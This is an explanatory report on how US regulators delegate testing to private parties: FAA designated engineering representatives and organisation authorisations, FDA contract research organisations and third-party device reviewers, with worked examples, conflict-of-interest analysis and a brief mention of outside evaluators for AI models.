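# Private Testing under Government Oversight: Aircraft Certification, Drug Trials and the Evaluation of AI Systems

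## What it means to delegate testing to private bodies

Governments that regulate dangerous or complicated products rarely test everything themselves. A regulator often relies on tests by private people and companies, or on their judgment that the results satisfy the law, while keeping the power to supervise, inspect and reject the work. American aviation and drug regulation both work this way, in quite different forms. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises private engineers to act in its name, under a power dating from the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges medicines largely from studies that drug companies commission and pay for.

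Delegated testing involves a regulator, a regulated company that wants to bring a product to market, and a private tester. A private tester is any non-government person or body whose tests or findings the regulator relies on. It may be a separate firm, a self-employed consultant or an employee of the regulated company. In aircraft certification, engineers employed by a manufacturer routinely act as the government's representatives on that manufacturer's aircraft.

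Regulators delegate largely because they are short of people. The FAA has around 48,000 employees, according to Flying's *Designated Engineering Representatives Key Players in Aviation Maintenance*, and still needs outside engineers to check that data meet its standards. A draft revision of the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* describes these engineers' work as a way to cut the agency's workload and stretch limited resources. AI policy has taken up the idea for similar reasons, since many of the people who know how to test the most capable models work for the companies that train them, and few work for governments. Laws and bills from 2026 therefore give outside evaluators a part in checking models or their developers, in some cases under a government licence.

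### An aircraft part and a generic drug

Suppose a manufacturer wants to fit a new metal bracket inside an airliner. Its engineers calculate the loads and stresses on the bracket, perhaps pull a few samples apart on a test rig, and write a report with drawings. The report then goes to a designated engineering representative (DER), an individual engineer whom the FAA authorises to find that technical data comply with its rules. DERs specialise, in this case in structures. According to the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representatives (DER)*, a DER needs an engineering degree or its equivalent, as well as technical knowledge and experience.

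The DER decides only whether these data show that the bracket meets the airworthiness requirements that apply to it. If they do, the DER signs a standard FAA form. The signature is a finding of compliance, a formal determination that a design or item of data meets a rule. Under the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (2017), the DER must follow the same procedures as an FAA engineer doing the same job. The DER may not interpret the regulations, and must ask the FAA if their meaning is unclear or if the bracket uses an unconventional material that raises a question about them.

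A company that wants to sell a generic version of a tablet generally has to show, through a bioequivalence study, that its tablet delivers the active ingredient to the body as the original does. It need not repeat the large trials that the original maker ran on patients. The company is the bioequivalence study's sponsor, meaning it initiates the study and answers to the regulator for it. Very often it hires a contract research organisation (CRO), a company that runs all or part of a drug study for a fee.

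The usual design is simple enough. In the FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), the agency recommends healthy volunteers, generally non-smoking adults with no existing medical conditions. For most products each volunteer takes a single dose of the generic and, on another occasion, a single dose of the original, in random order, so that every person serves as his or her own comparison. Staff draw blood at intervals after each dose, and a laboratory measures how much of the drug it contains. Two quantities carry most of the weight:

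- The peak concentration, written Cmax, reflects how fast the body absorbs the drug.
- The area under the curve of concentration against time, AUC = ∫C(t) dt, reflects how much of the drug the body absorbs in total.

By statute, a generic drug is bioequivalent if the rate and extent of its absorption do not differ significantly from the original's under similar experimental conditions. The CRO reports its measurements to the sponsor, which submits them to the FDA with its application. The sponsor must also submit its other bioequivalence studies of the same formulation, including failed ones. Otherwise, a company could repeat the experiment until it got a passing result and submit only that one.

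### Evidence, finding and decision

Testing and approving a product involves three jobs: producing evidence by calculation or experiment, finding whether the evidence meets a rule, and deciding whether the product may go on the market. People tend to describe both the engineer and the laboratory as "testing the product for the government", which doesn't distinguish between these jobs.

For the bracket, the manufacturer's own engineers produce the evidence and the DER makes the finding. The FAA decides whether to approve the aircraft design, which it does by issuing a type certificate. The FAA also calls the DER's signature an "approval", but this is an approval of data. According to the agency's handbook, it is not a design approval, and the applicant is still responsible for showing compliance.

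For the tablet, the CRO only produces the evidence, much like a hired laboratory. FDA staff judge whether the results establish bioequivalence, and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug. A DER's role is more like that of a deputised official.

This difference affects what can go wrong. If a DER signs for data that do not comply, the government's own finding is false, and FAA employees may never have read the report. Under the draft handbook, the FAA may review a submission fully, briefly or not at all, but a DER must review all the pertinent data every time. If a dishonest CRO invents blood concentrations, FDA reviewers can read the whole study carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the data were falsified in a laboratory they did not watch.

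The same person sometimes supplies the evidence and makes the finding. Under *Representatives of the Administrator*, the part of the FAA's regulations that governs private designees, a flight test pilot DER may fly the test, write up the results and approve them. An engineer can also represent the FAA in one task and the applicant in another on the same project. When a manufacturer has to classify a design change as major or minor, a DER may help with the analysis as the applicant's representative, but the FAA makes the final decision.

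Sometimes nobody makes a finding on the government's behalf. The FAA, for example, authorises certain aircraft equipment under Technical Standard Orders, relying on the applicant's own statement that the equipment conforms. Saying that a product "went through" a regulator therefore doesn't show which parts of the work someone outside the company did.

Delegation can also include the decision to issue a certificate. An Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) from the FAA allows an organisation, often a manufacturer, to have its own staff make findings on the FAA's behalf. These staff, called unit members, form an identifiable unit of at least two people within the organisation. The United States Code's *Issuance of certificates* allows the FAA to delegate issuing a certificate as well as the examination, testing and inspection that precede it. In practice, the FAA lets selected organisations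 issue type certificates but never lets an individual DER do so.

### Whose authority the tester uses

The table compares a DER with a CRO working on an ordinary drug study. It leaves out ODA holders, whose unit members work much like company DERs but under an authorisation held by their employer.

| | DER | CRO |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the tester | The FAA, from qualified applicants; for a company DER, the employer requests the appointment | The sponsor |
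| Who pays | The employer or, for a consultant, the client | The sponsor |
| Whose authority the tester uses | The FAA's | No government authority; the CRO works under contract |
| Who supervises | The FAA office that manages the DER | The sponsor; the FDA inspects |
| Who can remove the tester | The FAA, at any time; the employer can also end a company DER's designation | The sponsor, by ending the contract; the FDA can reject the CRO's studies |

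The two columns are nearly the same on pay, since in both systems the side that wants a favourable result provides the money. A company DER works for a manufacturer and may approve data only for that manufacturer. A consultant DER is self-employed and may work for any client, according to the FAA's archived page *Designated Engineering Representative (DER)*. Neither is a federal employee, though both represent the FAA when they sign.

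The columns differ almost completely on authority. A DER exercises power delegated by the FAA, and under the United States Code the head of the agency may rescind that delegation at any time for any reason he or she considers appropriate. The agency may also reconsider a delegate's action on its own initiative, and anyone affected by the action may ask it to do so. If the agency finds the action unreasonable or unwarranted, it must change or reverse it.

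A contract research organization (CRO) has no such delegated authority to lose. The eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the federal rules on trials of experimental drugs, defines a CRO as an independent contractor that takes on one or more of the sponsor's obligations, such as designing the study plan, monitoring the work or preparing material for the FDA. A companion rule, *Transfer of obligations to a contract research organization*, requires the sponsor to put the transfer in writing, and any obligation not covered there stays with the sponsor. Many bioequivalence studies of generic drugs fall under separate regulations, but in those studies too, the CRO works for the company, and the company submits the results to the government.

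In the United States, contract research organisations do not hold a general licence. The closest equivalent to a register for generic drugs is a yearly notice to the FDA. The agency's *Self-Identification of Generic Drug Facilities, Sites, and Organizations* (2016) explains that sites that run bioequivalence studies, or analyse samples from them, must identify themselves each year once a generic application names them. A site gives its name, address, contact details and type of business, but does not have to pass an assessment. Sites that only do testing pay no annual facility fee. The law sets no explicit penalty for a testing site that fails to identify itself, although this may make an inspection more likely.

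The FDA cannot discipline a CRO by revoking its status, because a CRO has none, but it can refuse the CRO's data. The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* lists four public notices between 2016 and 2025 in which the agency declared studies from particular research companies unacceptable. The agency also reminds sponsors and applicants there that they are responsible for the integrity of their study data. Refusing data therefore harms the drug companies that bought the studies as well as the CRO that ran them. This is less targeted than withdrawing one engineer's designation, and it works only after somebody has noticed a problem.

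### Testing a product and auditing a company

A test examines a product, for example by pulling a bracket apart or measuring the amount of a drug in blood. An audit checks whether an organisation has procedures, whether its staff follow them, and whether its records would let an outsider reconstruct what happened. A good result on one is weak evidence about the other, because a company with immaculate training files can still design a bracket that cracks, and a careless laboratory can get the right measurement by luck.

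Aviation rules contain a clear case of an audit. Before a company can hold an ODA, the FAA must approve its procedures manual, and the manual must include a process for the company to audit its own unit from time to time and to record any corrective action. An auditor doing this work could establish that unit members had the right training and that the records were complete. The auditor would not thereby learn whether any particular aircraft part is strong enough. (The company is also auditing itself, which is a separate weakness.)

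FDA inspections of drug studies resemble audits. *Overview of Reserve Samples* (Yeh, 2022), a talk by an FDA chemist, described a study in which the sponsor had used a contract research organization to collect and process blood samples at the later time points. Inspectors found that some of the paperwork for those samples was missing or inconsistent. Nobody could reconstruct the conditions the samples had gone through, and the reviewers concluded that some of the concentration data were unreliable. Reaching that conclusion did not require measuring the drug again, but it left the true concentrations unknown, as an audit usually does.

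Private firms both run drug studies and audit them. *AAM, BMS ask FDA to acknowledge role of third parties* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports industry comments on a draft FDA guidance about data integrity. The commenters pointed out that third parties often operate the sites that run the studies it covers, and often audit those sites too. They wanted the FDA to acknowledge that these firms share responsibility for compliance. Under this arrangement, a sponsor can pay one company to measure the drug in blood samples and another to check the first company's procedures.

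### Conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when someone who owes an honest judgment to one party also has a financial or personal stake that could bias that judgment. The conflict comes from the person's position, so a DER who has never signed a bad report in thirty years still has one if the manufacturer pays the salary, as does a scrupulous CRO that hopes for the sponsor's next contract. Corporate independence does not remove the conflict, since a separate firm with one large customer may have more to lose than a salaried engineer with a secure job.

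The stake can matter even when it doesn't lead to fraud. In another of the cases that Yeh presented, a clinical site had to keep reserve samples of the drugs it tested so that the FDA could later verify what the volunteers had taken. The site received three shipments but kept samples from only two, and told inspectors that the sponsor had instructed it to do so. The leftover drugs from the third shipment turned up at a storage company, which resolved the problem, and there is no suggestion that anyone had swapped them. Still, the site had followed its customer's instruction instead of a federal regulation.

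US drug rules address part of the problem through disclosure. The FDA's *Federal Regulations for Clinical Investigators* explains that sponsors must identify and disclose any financial interest of a clinical investigator that could affect the reliability of the data. Disclosing the interest shows the regulator where to look more closely but does not remove it. For company DERs, the FAA's draft handbook instead says that the employer must allow the engineer enough independence and time to represent the agency properly.

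The value of that depends on what the employer can do to an engineer who refuses to sign. Under FAA regulations, a designation based on an employer's recommendation ends when the employer requests it in writing or when the engineer leaves the job. A company DER who loses the job therefore also loses the government appointment, but keeps any separate appointment as a consultant DER.

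## Deciding what to delegate and what the regulator keeps

Regulators put up with these conflicts of interest because they would otherwise need far more specialists than they have. In aviation, a designee is any private person or organisation authorised to act for the FAA on defined tasks, so the term now covers both DERs and ODA holders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about 13,400 individual designees and 180 designated organisations in 2004, against roughly 4,100 FAA inspection staff. According to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004), designees performed more than 90 percent of the FAA's certification activities.

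That percentage covers medical examinations and pilots' flying tests as well as stress calculations, so it doesn't mean that private engineers made nine-tenths of the difficult judgments about aircraft design. The largest group of designees, 4,945 people, were doctors who certify that pilots are medically fit to fly, and only 2,725 were DERs.

GAO also asked 62 aviation experts, including designees, FAA staff, academics and industry representatives, what the designee programmes did well. They ranked extra resources for the FAA as the main strength and faster approvals second. Forty-six rated access to industry's technical expertise a great or very great strength. Boeing officials told GAO that designees had shortened certification times. The programmes also save taxpayers money, because manufacturers pay their own DERs and most other individual designees can charge applicants a fee.

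These reasons call for different remedies. Congress could fix a shortage of staff with a larger budget, but money alone would not give FAA engineers the knowledge that comes from designing a particular aircraft. For example, AIN (2026), citing a later GAO study, reports that in July 2025 two FAA certification branches were short of eight employees with experience of electric propulsion, while the agency had 23 such projects under way. FAA officials told GAO that the gap was not slowing certification. Still, GAO's *Electric Aircraft* (2026) records no type certificate for a crewed electric aircraft as of March 2026, although the FAA began evaluating applications in 2018. Eight salaries are a small expense for an agency of 48,000 people, which suggests that the FAA can afford the right engineers but has trouble finding or training them.

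The FAA copes with increasingly complicated aircraft largely by delegating more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*. The agency also wants to deal with fewer individuals and more organisations. In its latest ODA order, quoted in *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) from the aviation trade association NATA, the FAA says that managing organisations is more efficient than managing many individual designees.

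### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

Downer argues that the FAA would need designees even if it had unlimited money (*Watching the Watchmaker*, 2009, a working paper that became the article *Trust and technology*, 2010). Downer's main example is the test of whether a jet engine can survive hitting birds. Testers run the engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The birds must strike where the engine is most vulnerable, and somebody has to decide where that is. On most modern engines the critical point is the leading edge of a fan blade, but on some designs it could be the blade's root or trailing edge. The speed is also open to dispute. The FAA chose 200 knots because it believed that a faster bird would put less stress on the blade's critical point. The Air Line Pilots Association doubted this and pointed out that airliners were flying faster than that at low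 altitude.

Downer argues from such cases that written rules cannot settle whether a test represents what will happen in flight, so somebody has to use judgment. Good judgment, on this account, depends on tacit knowledge, the practical understanding people gain by working closely with a technology. The manufacturer's engineers have this knowledge and FAA staff mostly do not. But FAA staff can learn which engineers are competent and honest, because they deal with them constantly and hear what colleagues think of them. The FAA therefore ends up assessing the people who assess the aircraft, which Downer calls "second-order" regulation.

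Those people work for the manufacturer, which raises an obvious concern about their independence. Official inquiries have tended to answer that manufacturers want safe aircraft as much as the FAA does. For example, airlines cancelled options on the DC-10 after a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete. A company whose future depends on a new aircraft may tolerate more risk than the public would, and certification would be unnecessary if self-interest were enough to ensure safety.

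A stronger reply to Downer is that the FAA's stated policy leaves routine work to designees and keeps the most critical matters for its own staff, who could then judge the technology directly. Downer cites the Boeing 747-400 as a counterexample. An internal FAA review in 1989 found that the agency had delegated practically all the certification work on that aircraft's advanced flight management system, because its staff did not know the system well enough to contribute to the test requirements or verify compliance. In the branches responsible for advanced computer systems, designees handled an estimated 75 to 95 percent of the test plans.

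But the 1989 review also counts against the strongest version of Downer's claim. Delegation was lowest in less innovative fields such as aircraft structures, so FAA engineers apparently could judge some designs themselves. Other evidence is ambiguous. In a 2004 study, GAO examined the training records of 90 certification engineers and found that 43 percent had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification. Many had taken management courses instead. Downer takes this as a sign that the FAA's real work is managing people. It could equally mean that the agency had neglected its engineers' technical skills, a problem that training could at least reduce.

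The Boeing 787's batteries support Downer's argument better. AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work* quotes the National Transportation Safety Board on why the FAA missed the fire risk. FAA certification staff did not recognise that a short circuit inside one cell could start overheating that spread through the battery, so they did not require a test for it. Keeping a finding in government hands helps only if somebody there understands the subject, and here the FAA's own engineers missed the hazard. Downer's argument is too broad for aircraft in general, but it fairly describes what happens with new technology.

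### How the FAA divides up a project

The FAA makes some of these choices in advance and others separately for each project. For a new aircraft design, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. **Exclude what no designee may do.** In 2004, FAA policy barred designees from making rules, from carrying out surveillance or enforcement against manufacturers and airlines, and from issuing type certificates. Some designated organisations could, however, issue supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to an existing aircraft design, and the FAA later gave certain ODA holders the same power.
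2. **Get a plan from the applicant.** The FAA's template for a certification plan asks for a description of the project, a safety assessment, a schedule and the certification basis, meaning the set of rules that the design must meet. It also has a space for designees to sign. Under the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2018), which a new order has since replaced, an ODA holder announced many projects to the agency in a "program notification letter".
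3. **Settle the standard.** If existing rules don't fit the design, the FAA has to decide what will apply, for example by setting special conditions. Of the 23 electric projects, only the aircraft from Joby Aviation and Archer Aviation had received their own airworthiness criteria when AIN reported on them.
4. **Apply the legal limits.** For critical design features of airliners, the FAA may not delegate a finding of compliance, or the review of a required safety assessment, until it has validated the underlying assumptions about human factors, such as how pilots will react to a failure. The statute, which CustomsMobile reproduces, makes an exception for routine tasks. Congress added this limit in 2020, after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.
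5. **Divide up the remaining findings.** FAA policy, as GAO described it, is to weigh the risk of delegating a task, whether industry has experience of it, and whether defined standards and procedures exist. The agency can then make a finding itself or leave it to a designee. In some cases it can also accept the applicant's own showing of compliance without a separate finding from a unit member.

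The bracket from the earlier example would probably go to a DER at the last step, because its purpose is familiar and engineers have calculated loads on similar parts many times. If the manufacturer made it from an unfamiliar composite, FAA engineers would have more reason to settle the test method and perhaps to review the results themselves.

An FAA office must also be able to supervise whatever it delegates. The FAA's *Managing AVS Delegation Programs* (2024) requires each office that appoints designees to decide whether it needs a particular designee and has the "ability to manage" that designee. This is sensible, but an office can apply it properly only if it knows how many supervisors it needs. The federal audit *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* found that the agency had no comprehensive way to work out how many it needed to oversee ODA holders.

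The FAA now plans its supervision of ODA holders with a risk formula, severity × likelihood = risk. The FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025) explains that a team gave each delegated function a severity rating. Likelihood depends on how many corrective actions the company has yet to carry out, with more weight on systemic problems. Functions with higher scores get more checks. The FAA uses the formula to decide how closely to watch work it has already delegated, and decides separately whether to delegate the work at all.

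The FAA depends on the applicant to describe the project, and this is the weak point in the process. If a plan presents an unusual feature as ordinary, the engineer who reads it may see no reason to keep the finding. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* lists two relevant changes. The agency has given manufacturers more guidance on identifying safety-critical information in their applications, and it now treats a design change to an airliner as major if it would appreciably affect airworthiness.

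The law has also shifted away from delegation by default. Before 2020, Congress required the FAA to "delegate fully" to an ODA holder the functions listed in the holder's procedures manual. Under the repealed text, available on CustomsMobile, the agency could limit the delegation only if a later inspection or other investigation showed that safety and the public interest required it. FAA staff who were only uneasy about a new technology would have had trouble meeting that test.

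### Outside reviewers for medical devices

The FDA assesses drugs itself but lets private organisations do the first review of some medical devices. These devices need a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Congress created the third-party programme in 1997, and the FDA's *510(k) Third-Party Review Program* describes participation as voluntary.

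A manufacturer that uses the programme sends its submission to a private reviewer accredited by the FDA. The reviewer asks the manufacturer to fix any deficiencies, then sends the submission to the FDA with a written review and a recommendation. FDA staff check the submission and make the final decision. If they need more information, they put the submission on hold, and the reviewer has to answer their questions. By law the FDA has 30 days to decide, not counting time on hold.

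The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) gives these results for the last three complete fiscal years, which begin in October:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions accepted | 77 | 68 | 67 |
| Average days before the file reached the FDA | 102 | 96 | 74 |
| Average days of FDA review, excluding holds | 31 | 29 | 41 |
| Average total days, including holds | 158 | 149 | 141 |
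| FDA decisions within 30 days | 87% | 84% | 71% |
| FDA requests for more information, per submission | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Few manufacturers use the programme. The 510k Database's *Third-Party Review*, an unofficial count, found 3,434 third-party reviews among 166,200 submissions between 1980 and 2025, or about 2.1 percent. The programme did not exist before 1997, so the share since then must be higher, but 60 or 70 cases a year is still few. Of the nine accredited organisations on the FDA's list, only two completed five or more submissions in any year from 2023 onwards.

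The evidence on speed is mixed. The average total time fell by 17 days between 2023 and 2025, yet the FDA's own part of the review grew longer. The FDA's figures don't include ordinary submissions, so they can't show whether a manufacturer saves time by going to a private reviewer. The average for the first half of fiscal 2026 was only 106 days, but 15 of the 43 submissions were still waiting for a decision, and slow cases are more likely to be among those 15.

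The FDA doesn't publish a re-review rate. Its staff look at every submission before deciding, so in one sense the rate is 100 percent. They ask for more information about once for every three or four submissions, which is a better guide to how often the private review leaves them unsatisfied.

From October 2022 to March 2026, private reviewers recommended clearance in all 233 completed cases. The FDA cleared 203 of those devices and found that nine were not substantially equivalent. Manufacturers withdrew 16 more, and the other five closed without a decision on equivalence. The reviewers' perfect record of favourable recommendations is less suspicious than it looks, because they work with manufacturers to fix deficiencies before sending a file to the FDA, and a manufacturer with a hopeless case may give up before then. Even so, without the FDA's second review, the nine devices it refused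 would presumably have reached the market.

That second review also limits what the programme can save, since a government employee still has to read every file. The FAA gets much more out of its designees because it can accept a DER's finding without reviewing the data, but this also increases the risk that nobody in government will notice a mistake.

### Criteria for delegating

Severity of error cannot alone determine what a regulator should delegate, though it is the natural place to start. Almost any structural part of an airliner could kill people if it failed, and the FAA could not make every finding about such parts itself. Severity is more useful for deciding how much checking a delegated finding should get. A regulator might accept a designee's finding on a cabin fitting without further checks and have a second engineer repeat the calculations for a wing joint.

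**Novelty** is a stronger reason for the regulator to keep a finding. With a familiar design, the regulator can compare the result with years of experience and notice when a designee makes a strange judgment. The 787 battery had no such history. But regulators tend to know least about new technology, so they are worst at making the findings they most need to keep. In those cases, it may be better to delay approval or bring in independent specialists than to choose between an uninformed official and the manufacturer's own engineer.

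**Clarity of the standard** matters because a private tester can apply a clear rule without deciding what the public should tolerate. Measuring the concentration of a drug in blood requires little judgment of that kind. Choosing the bird's speed for an engine bird-strike test requires much more, because the speed determines how demanding the test is. A regulator can set the speed itself, after hearing from industry, and still let someone else run the test.

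**Ease of re-checking** varies with the type of work. Another engineer can repeat a stress calculation from the drawings and the report, and FDA staff can reread a device file. It is much harder to establish afterwards what happened in a laboratory on a particular day, so the regulator may need to send an observer or require the tester to keep samples. In a related comparison, Downer notes that health inspectors can't visit every restaurant but can check a sample, because they are able to inspect any one of them. An agency that couldn't competently inspect even one case would learn little from sampling.

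The last criterion is **whether the regulator keeps enough skill to disagree**, and the other four depend on it. Someone in government must be able to recognise that a design is new, or that a test is easier than it looks. The FAA once tried to get this knowledge by hiring national specialists. According to Downer, it identified 23 fields in which it needed one, but authorised only 11 positions and filled eight. Hiring a few experts is probably not enough, because engineers also learn by doing ordinary work. If an agency delegates every routine finding, its junior staff lose the cases that would have taught them to judge difficult ones, so it may have to keep some work that a designee could do well.

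## Appointing and supervising aviation designees

When the FAA delegates a finding, it has to choose the person or company, define what they may do, check their work and, if necessary, remove them. Section 44702(d) of Title 49 of the United States Code allows the agency to delegate. Part 183 of its regulations describes the kinds of designee and what each may do, and internal orders set the procedures that FAA staff follow.

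Those orders have changed recently. The FAA's *Designee Management Policy* (2025), also called Order 8000.95D, now governs DERs and other individual designees. The FAA's separate order on ODAs used to rely on an older designee order, 8100.8, for many details. The ODA order still referred to 8100.8 after the FAA cancelled it, so the agency issued a memorandum in April 2024 to fill the gap. That memorandum has now lapsed. According to the FAA's *Crosswalk*, which traces what became of earlier policies, it was incorporated into a new ODA order, 8100.15C, which the FAA issued on October 1, 2025.

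### Becoming a DER

An annex to the 2024 memorandum, the FAA's *Supportive Policy for Memorandum AVS60-FY24-PM04*, reproduces the old order's requirements for engineers, which give a good idea of how the FAA judges applicants. An engineer had to submit a statement of qualifications, a cover letter with plans for the work, and evaluation forms backed by evidence of experience. A false statement in any of these was grounds for refusal.

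The basic requirement was eight years of progressively responsible engineering experience. An engineering degree could replace up to four of those years. Someone without a degree could count 40 credit hours of engineering courses as one year, again up to four. Some specialists needed more. A flight test pilot needed 2,000 hours in command of an aircraft (1,000 for helicopters) and 100 hours of experimental flight testing in a similar type. An engineer who wanted to approve software needed to have worked in a technically responsible role through a complete development cycle, though experience from several projects could be combined to make up the cycle.

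Applicants also had to supply three technical references. These are fairly weak evidence, because the applicant picks the referees, and the rules let the same people vouch for the applicant's character. Many applicants needed previous direct dealings with the FAA, which are probably more informative. This requirement fits Downer's account of an agency that learns whom to trust by working with people.

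The FAA could appoint or refuse the applicant, or name him or her a "candidate", a provisional status with its own supervision. Meeting the criteria did not guarantee an appointment, because the FAA also applied the tests of need and ability to manage described earlier.

Consultant DERs applied in their own names. For a company DER, the employer wrote the letter requesting the appointment, vouched for the engineer's technical competence and could suggest limits on the engineer's authority. The manufacturer can also end the designation by writing to the FAA, so it has influence over both the start and the end of the designation.

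### What a DER may sign

FAA regulations list nine kinds of DER, covering structures, engine installations, systems and equipment, radio, engines, propellers, flight analysis, flight testing and noise. The FAA publishes charts of the functions it can authorise in each specialty, and each DER's letter of appointment sets out which of these he or she may perform, so two structures DERs may have quite different powers.

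The DER uses FAA Form 8110-3, the compliance statement mentioned earlier, either to approve the data or to recommend approval. A DER who approves the data makes the finding on the FAA's behalf, while one who recommends approval has reviewed the data and believes they comply but leaves the finding to the FAA.

Noise certification shows why the FAA might want designees to approve some items and only recommend approval of others. An acoustical DER may witness a noise test and approve the measurements, but may only recommend approval of the test plan and the final compliance report. The regulations also bar the DER from approving an alternative to the prescribed noise procedures, or from deciding that a design change has no acoustical effect. The DER can therefore judge whether the aircraft's noise was recorded properly, while the FAA decides what counts as a fair test. This division is sensible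 as long as the FAA still has staff who can judge the quality of a test plan.

### A repair from test to signature

Suppose an airline finds a crack in a beam under the cabin floor of an airliner. Replacing the beam would take weeks, so the airline's engineers propose to bolt a metal splice plate across the damaged section. They hire a consultant structures DER to approve the repair data. (The case and its figures are invented.)

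The DER first checks that the letter of appointment covers this kind of repair, then reads the load calculation. The engineers worked out that the joint will carry at most 20 kilonewtons in service, roughly the weight of two tonnes. The airworthiness rules normally require a safety factor of 1.5, so the joint must withstand 30 kilonewtons without breaking.

The engineers then build six sample joints and pull them apart. The DER needs to know that the samples match the drawing in alloy, hole size and bolts, because results from a better joint would not apply to the real one. In a manufacturer's certification project, another kind of designee, the designated manufacturing inspection representative, can inspect prototype parts to check this. Here the DER might ask for the inspection records or look at the samples in person.

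On average the six joints break at 40 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The DER cannot simply compare 40 with 30, because about half of all such joints would be weaker than average. If the beam's failure would cost the structure its integrity, the usual standard for material strength is a value that at least 99 percent of parts would exceed, with 95 percent confidence. For six samples from a normal distribution, that means subtracting about 5.06 standard deviations from the average:

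design strength = 40 − (5.06 × 1.2) ≈ 33.9 kilonewtons

margin of safety = (33.9 ÷ 30) − 1 ≈ 0.13

The joint passes with 13 percent to spare. If the standard deviation had been 2.5, however, the design strength would be about 27.4 kilonewtons and the repair would fail, even though all six samples would probably have broken well above 30. An engineer in a hurry could be reassured by those six results and approve the repair.

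The DER also has to consider fatigue. Cracks can start at any new bolt hole, so a repair that is strong enough today may need regular inspections later. A DER whose letter covers static strength but not fatigue can sign only for static strength, and someone with the right authority has to deal with fatigue.

Once satisfied, the DER fills in Form 8110-3, listing the aircraft, the drawings and reports examined, and the regulations they comply with. The DER then marks the data as approved and signs. The signature covers the engineering data, not the workmanship. Mechanics still have to install the plate as drawn, and someone authorised to return the aircraft to service has to sign for the installation separately.

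### Review, renewal and removal

The old rules set minimum levels of supervision for DERs and included one form for recording an FAA engineer's dealings with a DER and another for evaluating the DER's performance. Under the current FAA order, supervisors keep records in a web-based Designee Management System, and DERs ask each year to have their designation extended.

A DER may resign the designation at any time. Under FAA regulations, the designation also ends if the agency finds that the DER has not performed the duties properly, or if it no longer needs the DER's help. The agency can also suspend and later reinstate a DER. Like the statute, the regulations allow the head of the FAA to end a designation for any reason he or she considers appropriate.

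This broad power is useful because an FAA office that has lost confidence in a DER's judgment doesn't have to prove dishonesty, which could take years. But a DER can also lose the designation without having done anything wrong, and a DER who works as a consultant may lose their livelihood as a result. A regulator copying this model might want to give reasons and allow an appeal, while keeping the power to suspend immediately.

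### Authorising an organisation

The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) created the ODA program. It gave organisations a wider range of tasks than before, made more of them eligible and introduced what the agency called a systems-based approach to managing them. By July 2025 there were 74 active ODA holders and one suspended, according to slides for the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Webinar* (2025).

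FAA regulations require an ODA applicant to have enough staff, facilities and relevant experience, including experience with the FAA's procedures. As with a DER, the agency must also see a need for the delegation. GE Aerospace, a maker of jet engines, told the webinar that setting up its ODA took just under two years from the decision to have one.

The procedures manual is the centre of an ODA. It does much of what a letter of appointment does for a DER, because the company's unit members may perform only the functions listed in it. Besides the self-audits described earlier, it has to cover, among other things:

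- how the company carries out each function and keeps the records
- what knowledge and experience each position in the unit requires
- how the company appoints and trains unit members

Once the FAA has approved the manual, the company needs the FAA's approval to change any part of it except those the manual allows the company to change itself. If a change in staff, facilities or organisation could affect the unit's ability to do a task, unit members must stop doing that task until the FAA has approved the change. The company has 48 hours to report any change that could affect its eligibility.

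The regulations also require the company to keep the data behind most design approvals for as long as the ODA lasts, and the results of its own audits for five years. FAA staff may inspect its records and premises at any time and for any reason. After approval, the company must monitor reported problems in service and tell the FAA if it discovers that a part it approved doesn't meet the rules.

The company must give unit members enough authority to do their work and protect them from conflicting duties and other interference. The FAA strengthened its policy on interference under a 2020 statute that followed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Unit members may not issue a certificate until the FAA has made any findings it reserved for itself.

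An ODA expires on the date in the company's letter of designation unless it is renewed. The FAA may suspend or end the authorisation earlier for any reason, as with a DER. The company cannot transfer it.

### Letting companies choose their engineers

For an individual engineer, the main differences between the two arrangements are these:

| | DER | ODA unit member |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the engineer | The FAA | The company, under its approved manual; in some cases the FAA must also approve |
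| Where the limits are written | The letter of appointment | The company's procedures manual |
| Form for a finding of compliance | 8110-3 | 8100-9 |
| Who checks the engineer's work | The FAA office that manages the DER | The company's own audits, with an FAA team supervising the company |
| Whose authorisation the FAA can end | The engineer's | The company's |

A manufacturer's engineer who moves from being a company DER to working in an ODA unit may do the same work for the same salary. A company DER already depends on one employer, so the move doesn't create that conflict of interest. But no one at the FAA has to review the engineer's record and decide whether to trust it anymore. The agency relies instead on the company's judgment of its engineers.

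The penalties are also harder to use against organizations. The FAA can end one DER's designation without much disruption to the manufacturer's other projects. Suspending a large manufacturer's ODA could delay many projects, including good ones, and the FAA would have to take over the work or let it wait. The agency may therefore hesitate to suspend an ODA, and the company presumably knows this. Only one ODA was under suspension in July 2025, which is consistent with such reluctance but also with nearly every company doing well.

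The FAA has since taken back some decisions about individual unit members. In October 2021 it began requiring companies whose ODAs cover type certificates to get its approval for the unit members they choose. On the same day it issued a policy assigning FAA advisers to engineering and flight-test unit members at Boeing, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney. The 2025 order incorporates both policies. The FAA (2024) had said that the draft covered approval of these selections and communication between unit members and the agency. According to the FAA, the order also incorporates instructions from March 2025 for using the Designee Management System to record a unit member's continued poor performance, misconduct or lack of integrity. These steps restore some of the control the FAA lost when it stopped appointing the engineers itself, but they also take up some of the staff time that authorising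 organisations was meant to save.

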